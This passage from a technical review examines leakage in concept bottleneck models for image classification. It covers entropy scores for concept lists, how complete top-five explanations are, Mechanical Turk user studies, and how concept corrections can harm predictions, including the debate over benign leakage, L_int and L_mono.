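To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the activations with the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. They concluded that the model relied on leakage. But the size of the fall isn't a pure measure of leakage, because the final layer was trained on soft activations and might have worked better with rounded ones if they had retrained it.

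The test also included the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. Its accuracy changed by 0.0 points on the same CLIP-labelled concepts, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't leak. The test replaces only uncertain activations, and the CEM had these for only about 5% of the robots, so the test did not apply to most of its predictions.

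Another experiment shows that the CEM's vectors carry information beyond the named concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues trained the CEM on robots with six types of feet and tested it on robots with four new types, none of which had its own concept. A classifier given the vectors identified the new feet as pointed or flat with 99% accuracy.

### An entropy score that needs no labels

Without true concept values, researchers have to rely on less direct evidence. SIR, Sun and colleagues' removal test and NEC all work without concept labels, but they require a trained model. Tapli and colleagues propose a score that rates a concept list before any training, on the assumption that a good list produces a few strong matches for each image. They compute it as follows:

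1. Calculate an image's similarity to every concept and rescale it, as for the projection layer's training targets.
2. Keep the 100 highest scores.
3. Turn them into shares p_j with the softmax function.
4. Compute the entropy H = −Σ p_j ln p_j, and average it over all images.

A second version, which Tapli and colleagues call task-specific, averages the scores over all images of a class and then computes one entropy per class.

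If all 100 concepts match an image equally well, each has a share of 1% and the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 100 = 4.605. If 99 concepts score equally and the other scores 4 points higher, that concept's share is 36% and the entropy is 3.61. Lower values are better because they mean the shares are concentrated on fewer concepts. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally strong concepts that would produce the same entropy.

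| Concept list | ImageNet100 entropy | Equally strong concepts | CUB entropy | Equally strong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 39 | 4.305 | 74 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 90 | 4.491 | 89 |
| Random letter strings | 4.565 | 96 | 4.553 | 95 |

The relevant concepts came from GPT-3 for ImageNet100 and from human-designed attributes for CUB. Tapli and colleagues computed these values with SAIL, whose similarities vary more than CLIP's. The task-specific version gives the same order of lists, with values of 3.738, 4.545 and 4.579 on ImageNet100.

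The difference between relevant and irrelevant lists is large on ImageNet100 but small on CUB, where list length may account for part of it. Tapli and colleagues introduced the cut-off at 100 to make lists of different lengths comparable, but the top 100 scores of a long list tend to be more similar than those of a short one. CUB has 312 human-designed attributes, or 112 in the version that Debole and colleagues used. If the scores were pure noise from a standard normal distribution, the entropy would be about 4.5 for a list of 2,500 concepts, 4.4 for 312 and 4.2 for 112. A fairer comparison would use as many random strings as there are attributes.

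Tapli and colleagues say that no single threshold separates good concept lists from bad ones, because the distribution of scores differs between vision-language models. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the score can also help find and remove irrelevant concepts.

The task-specific version of the score is meant to distinguish relevant concept lists from those prone to leakage. However, the score depends only on how a list's similarities are distributed over the images. It doesn't involve the projection layer or the final layer, so every model trained on the same list gets the same value, whether or not it leaks. For example, random letter strings have an entropy of 4.565 on ImageNet100 for both the linear model that stayed accurate with them and the ReLU model that didn't.

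A low entropy doesn't rule out leakage either. A concept list of class names would probably give very low entropy, since each image would match one name strongly, but it would produce the circular explanations that LF-CBM's class-name filter prevents. With a more sensible list, the strongest matches may be correct while the final layer still relies on small differences among the weaker ones. Entropy doesn't measure which matches the model uses.

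## What leakage does to explanations and corrections

People use a CBM's concept scores to see why the model chose a class and to correct the model when a score is wrong. Leakage can undermine both uses, because an explanation can list sensible concepts while the decision depends on something else, and correcting a score can delete information that the final layer used. Two papers from 2026 show that some models can leak and still respond well to corrections, but those models learned from concept labels treated as true values, and the most successful had somewhere else to store the extra information. Label-free CBMs usually have neither such labels nor a separate place to store that information.

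### How much of a decision five concepts explain

An explanation from a CBM usually lists the few concepts that contributed most to the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested on CUB whether five concepts are enough. For each class, they kept the five final-layer weights with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero, and counted how many of the model's predictions changed.

| Model | Predictions that changed |
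|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

About half of LF-CBM's predictions depended on weights outside the top five. Picking one of the 200 species at random would change 99.5% of predictions, so LM4CV's five largest weights explain almost nothing about its decisions.

VLG-CBM was almost certain to pass this test because Srivastava and colleagues had already trained it at an NEC of 5, which left almost nothing to remove. The other three models had no such limit. An LF-CBM trained at an NEC of 5 would probably pass too.

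The test measures how complete a short explanation is, not whether the model leaks. A model that needs thirty relevant concepts per class would fail it. VLG-CBM with names like "bird pizza" would probably pass, since it needed fewer than two concepts per class score on average. Still, irrelevant concepts can more easily influence a decision unnoticed when a model has many small contributions. In LaBo, the top five concepts usually account for less than 0.01% of the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed LF-CBM's sparsity penalty. For one photograph of a poodle, the largest contributions included "a ram", "pepper" and "a person in a lab coat", and more than 4,500 other concepts supplied nearly all of the class score.

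Explanations can also change when accuracy doesn't. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet concept list with GPT-3, the concepts and weights behind individual predictions could be quite different from the original ones. Both sets of concepts were relevant, and an image may have several valid explanations, but the one a user sees depends partly on which list GPT-3 generated.

### What the user studies could detect

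Oikarinen and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one, described earlier, workers rated how well a concept's name fitted the ten images that most activated it. They agreed or strongly agreed in 76.4% of ratings for LF-CBM and 65.2% for the standard network. Four members of the research team repeated the task without knowing which model they were rating. They gave lower scores than the workers, but also rated LF-CBM higher, at 3.66 out of 5 compared with 3.30 for the standard network.

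In the other study, workers saw two explanations for the same ImageNet prediction and chose the more reasonable one. Each explanation listed the five concepts that contributed most, without their scores or any negative evidence. The study used 350 photographs that every model had classified correctly, and three workers judged each pair. It compared LF-CBM with standard networks whose neurons had automatically generated names. Workers preferred LF-CBM's explanation in 64.2% of ratings when the standard network had a dense final layer, and in 65.2% when it had a sparse one.

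Srivastava and colleagues used a similar task to compare VLG-CBM with LF-CBM and LM4CV, with 200 images per comparison and three workers per image. The workers modestly preferred VLG-CBM, which averaged 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is a tie and higher scores favour VLG-CBM.

Workers in these studies would probably reject an irrelevant name such as "bird pizza" as a reason for choosing a species, but they could not tell when a sensible name was attached to a score that measures something else. Suppose the activation for "a red head" is actually high only for one species of woodpecker. Its ten highest-scoring images would all show red-headed birds, and "a red head" would look like a good reason for predicting that woodpecker. To notice this, workers would need to see low scores for red-headed birds of other species, or high scores for that woodpecker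 when its head is hidden.

### How a correction can remove class information

In one example from Oikarinen and colleagues, LF-CBM classified a strainer as a "poke bonnet", a type of hat. The activation for "a hat" was 2.70 standard deviations above its average. When they set the activation to 0, which is the average, the final layer predicted "strainer" with its weights unchanged.

The value 0 is the concept's average over the training images, so it doesn't strictly mean "no hat". For a rare concept, 0 is close to the typical value for images without it, but for a concept that appears in half of the images, 0 would lie between "present" and "absent".

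A correction can do harm when an activation contains class information as well as information about the concept. Suppose that woodpeckers and finches in a dataset both have red heads, but the activation for "a red head" averages 2.4 on woodpeckers and 1.6 on finches. The final layer can exploit this difference by adding 5 × (activation − 2) to the woodpecker's lead over the finch. A user looks at a photograph of a woodpecker, sees the red head, and sets the activation to 2, the average for red-headed birds:

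| | Activation for "a red head" | Its effect on the woodpecker's lead | Effect of other concepts | Woodpecker's lead | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | Woodpecker |
| After | 2.0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Finch |

When the user entered a true fact about the bird, a correct prediction became wrong because the correction removed information the model had been using. The original activation reflected both the red head and the bird's resemblance to a woodpecker, and the corrected value no longer reflected the resemblance.

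This may explain much of the 14.7-point drop in accuracy that Skirzyński and colleagues measured when they gave a label-free CBM the true values of uncertain concepts. Corrections can also work, as in the strainer example, but one chosen example isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tried correcting the final layer's weights. They looked for wrong predictions where the concept activations seemed right, such as a hamper classified as a shopping basket. They then picked a concept that distinguishes the two classes, in this case "made of rope or string", raised its weight for the correct class and lowered its weight for the wrong one. Each weight changes by

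Δw = (Δa + b) / 2q,

where Δa is the wrong class's lead, b is the lead that the correct class should have afterwards, and q is the concept's activation. To turn a deficit of 1.0 into a lead of 0.5 with an activation of 2.5, each weight has to change by 0.3.

Five such edits fixed 38 predictions on ImageNet's validation images and broke 17, which raised accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. Oikarinen and colleagues report only edits that helped, so a typical edit may do worse. The gain doesn't show that the activation measures rope or string, because the edit would work equally well if the activation responded to anything else that is more common in photographs of hampers.

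### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all leakage would make CBMs impractical, because real concept lists are rarely complete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts may fail to recognise reptiles. Formally, I(Y; X | C) is above zero, meaning that the image X provides information about the class Y beyond what the true concept values C provide, and an accurate model needs a way to use that information.

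He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation has a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together hold the class information that the listed concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i stands for all the other concepts. The part that a correction changes adds as much information about the class as the true concept value does.

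To encourage this, he adds L_int to the training objective. L_int is the classification error after replacing every concept with its true value. He proves that minimising it also maximises I(Y; R | C), if corrections leave R unchanged and the final layer can represent the true class probabilities. He has no such proof for localisation, but expects it to follow because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

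His main experiments used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. One model was a hybrid CBM, which has 500 unnamed activations that can hold any information, in addition to the named concepts. With L_int, its accuracy was 73.31%, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained CBM, which leaks very little. The two models recognised the named concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%.

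The hybrid model trained with L_int and the CBM also used the concepts similarly. On average, they shared 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species, nearly as many as the 4.45 shared by two independently trained CBMs. Without L_int, the hybrid model shared only 2.01. Correcting concepts raised the hybrid model's accuracy only when it was trained with L_int.

Corrections are unusually helpful in this version of CUB because all birds of a species share the same concept labels, so each true value is also a clue to the species.

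Espinosa Zarlenga notes that a correction must not overwrite the activations that hold the leaked information. On an animal dataset reduced to nine of its 85 concepts, some models that represent each concept with a single number became less accurate as he made corrections, even after training with L_int.

### Harm from partial corrections

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximate sufficiency and localisation do not guarantee safe corrections.

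Their proof uses a small constructed example. The model has to predict Y = C + bU, where C is a named concept, U is an unnamed property, and each is 0 or 1. Take b = 10, and suppose the model's activation for C is wrong 1% of the time. An unnamed activation Z is 0 if the activation for C equals U, and 1 if they differ. The final layer therefore has to work out U by comparing the two activations. Here is a case where C is 1, U is 0 and the model gets C wrong:

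| | Activation for C | Z | Inferred U | Predicted Y | True Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Correcting C makes the model misread U, so the error grows from 1 to 10. Over all cases, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Yet localisation holds exactly, and Z falls only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. Verghese and colleagues show that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the sufficiency gap is arbitrarily small. Espinosa Zarlenga had warned in an earlier paper that his conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because whether a correction helps also depends on how the final layer uses the activations.

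L_int is also limited to the case in which a user corrects every concept. Verghese and colleagues propose a second term, L_mono, which penalises any increase in the classification loss when a user corrects one more concept. They tested both terms on CUB with hybrid CBMs that used CLIP's image embeddings, 50 human-labelled concepts and 32 unnamed activations. They trained models on 80 concept lists and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

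Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int alone, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the correction orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some point. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections was about 78% in all three cases. Corrections tended to do more harm when the concept list left more information about the species unexplained.

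These percentages overstate the harm because they include any increase in average loss above 0.00000001. With L_int alone, the largest increase during the corrections averaged 0.0054, or about a 0.5% fall in the typical probability of the correct species. Adding L_mono reduced that average to 0.0004. Because the losses are averaged over all the test images, some individual predictions could still have been harmed more.

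Corrections also helped very little. With L_int, a user who corrected all 50 concepts would lower the average loss by only 0.0019. The unnamed activations and the model's own concept scores probably already supplied most of the useful information, and CUB's labels for individual photographs are noisy.

### Whether the defence applies to label-free models

Espinosa Zarlenga says that his argument applies most strongly to label-free models, because machine-written concept lists are incomplete and the activations contain much more than the listed concepts. He infers this incompleteness from the models' lower accuracy compared with ordinary networks. The accuracy gap may understate how incomplete the lists are, since leakage can make up for missing concepts. But even if label-free models need leakage to be accurate, they mostly lack the conditions that made it benign in his experiments.

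Both L_int and L_mono require true concept values. In a direct-similarity model, the obvious substitute is the CLIP similarity, which is already the activation. Replacing the activation with itself changes nothing, so L_int becomes the ordinary classification loss and L_mono is always zero. For LF-CBM, using CLIP's scores as the true values would train the final layer to use whatever class information those scores leak.

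Espinosa Zarlenga did test L_int on CIFAR-10 with 143 concepts from a label-free pipeline. Leaky models that kept their extra information after corrections again responded well to them. But the corrections came from the pipeline's own labels. If the pipeline wrongly labels "wings" as present more often on trucks than on cars, setting the concept to that label could raise accuracy by revealing information about the class. A person looking at the photograph would mark wings as absent, so the test can't show how well the model would respond to human corrections.

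LF-CBM and LaBo also have no separate place for leaked information. They represent each concept with a single number, which a correction overwrites. The activations for other concepts may still contain some of the lost information, especially if the concept list is long, but the final layer's weights don't adjust to use it. The hybrid version of Post-hoc CBM is closer to the models in the defence because it has a second path from the embedding to the classes.

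Long concept lists make partial corrections unavoidable, since no user will check all 4,505 concepts in LF-CBM's ImageNet model. Verghese and colleagues suggest that correcting one concept but not related ones can produce combinations of activations that were absent from the final layer's training data. Machine-written lists contain many related phrases, so this could happen often.

The defence also relies on accurate scores for the named concepts. The hybrid CBM recognised its 22 concepts well and used leakage to supply information that those concepts did not cover. The LF-CBM that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on pictures of simple objects classified almost perfectly from inaccurate concept scores. In that model, leakage largely replaced the named concepts instead of adding to them.

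Critics of leakage object that users can't reconstruct a model's reasoning if its decisions depend on information outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can explain its decisions fully, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This is a good answer for a hybrid CBM, which can report the contribution of its unnamed activations separately, but a label-free CBM can't separate leaked information in this way. If "a red head" contributes 1.8 to the score for "woodpecker", and 1.0 of that comes from the bird's general resemblance to a woodpecker, all 1.8 is still attributed to the head in the explanation, which is therefore partly false, and the user can't tell which part.
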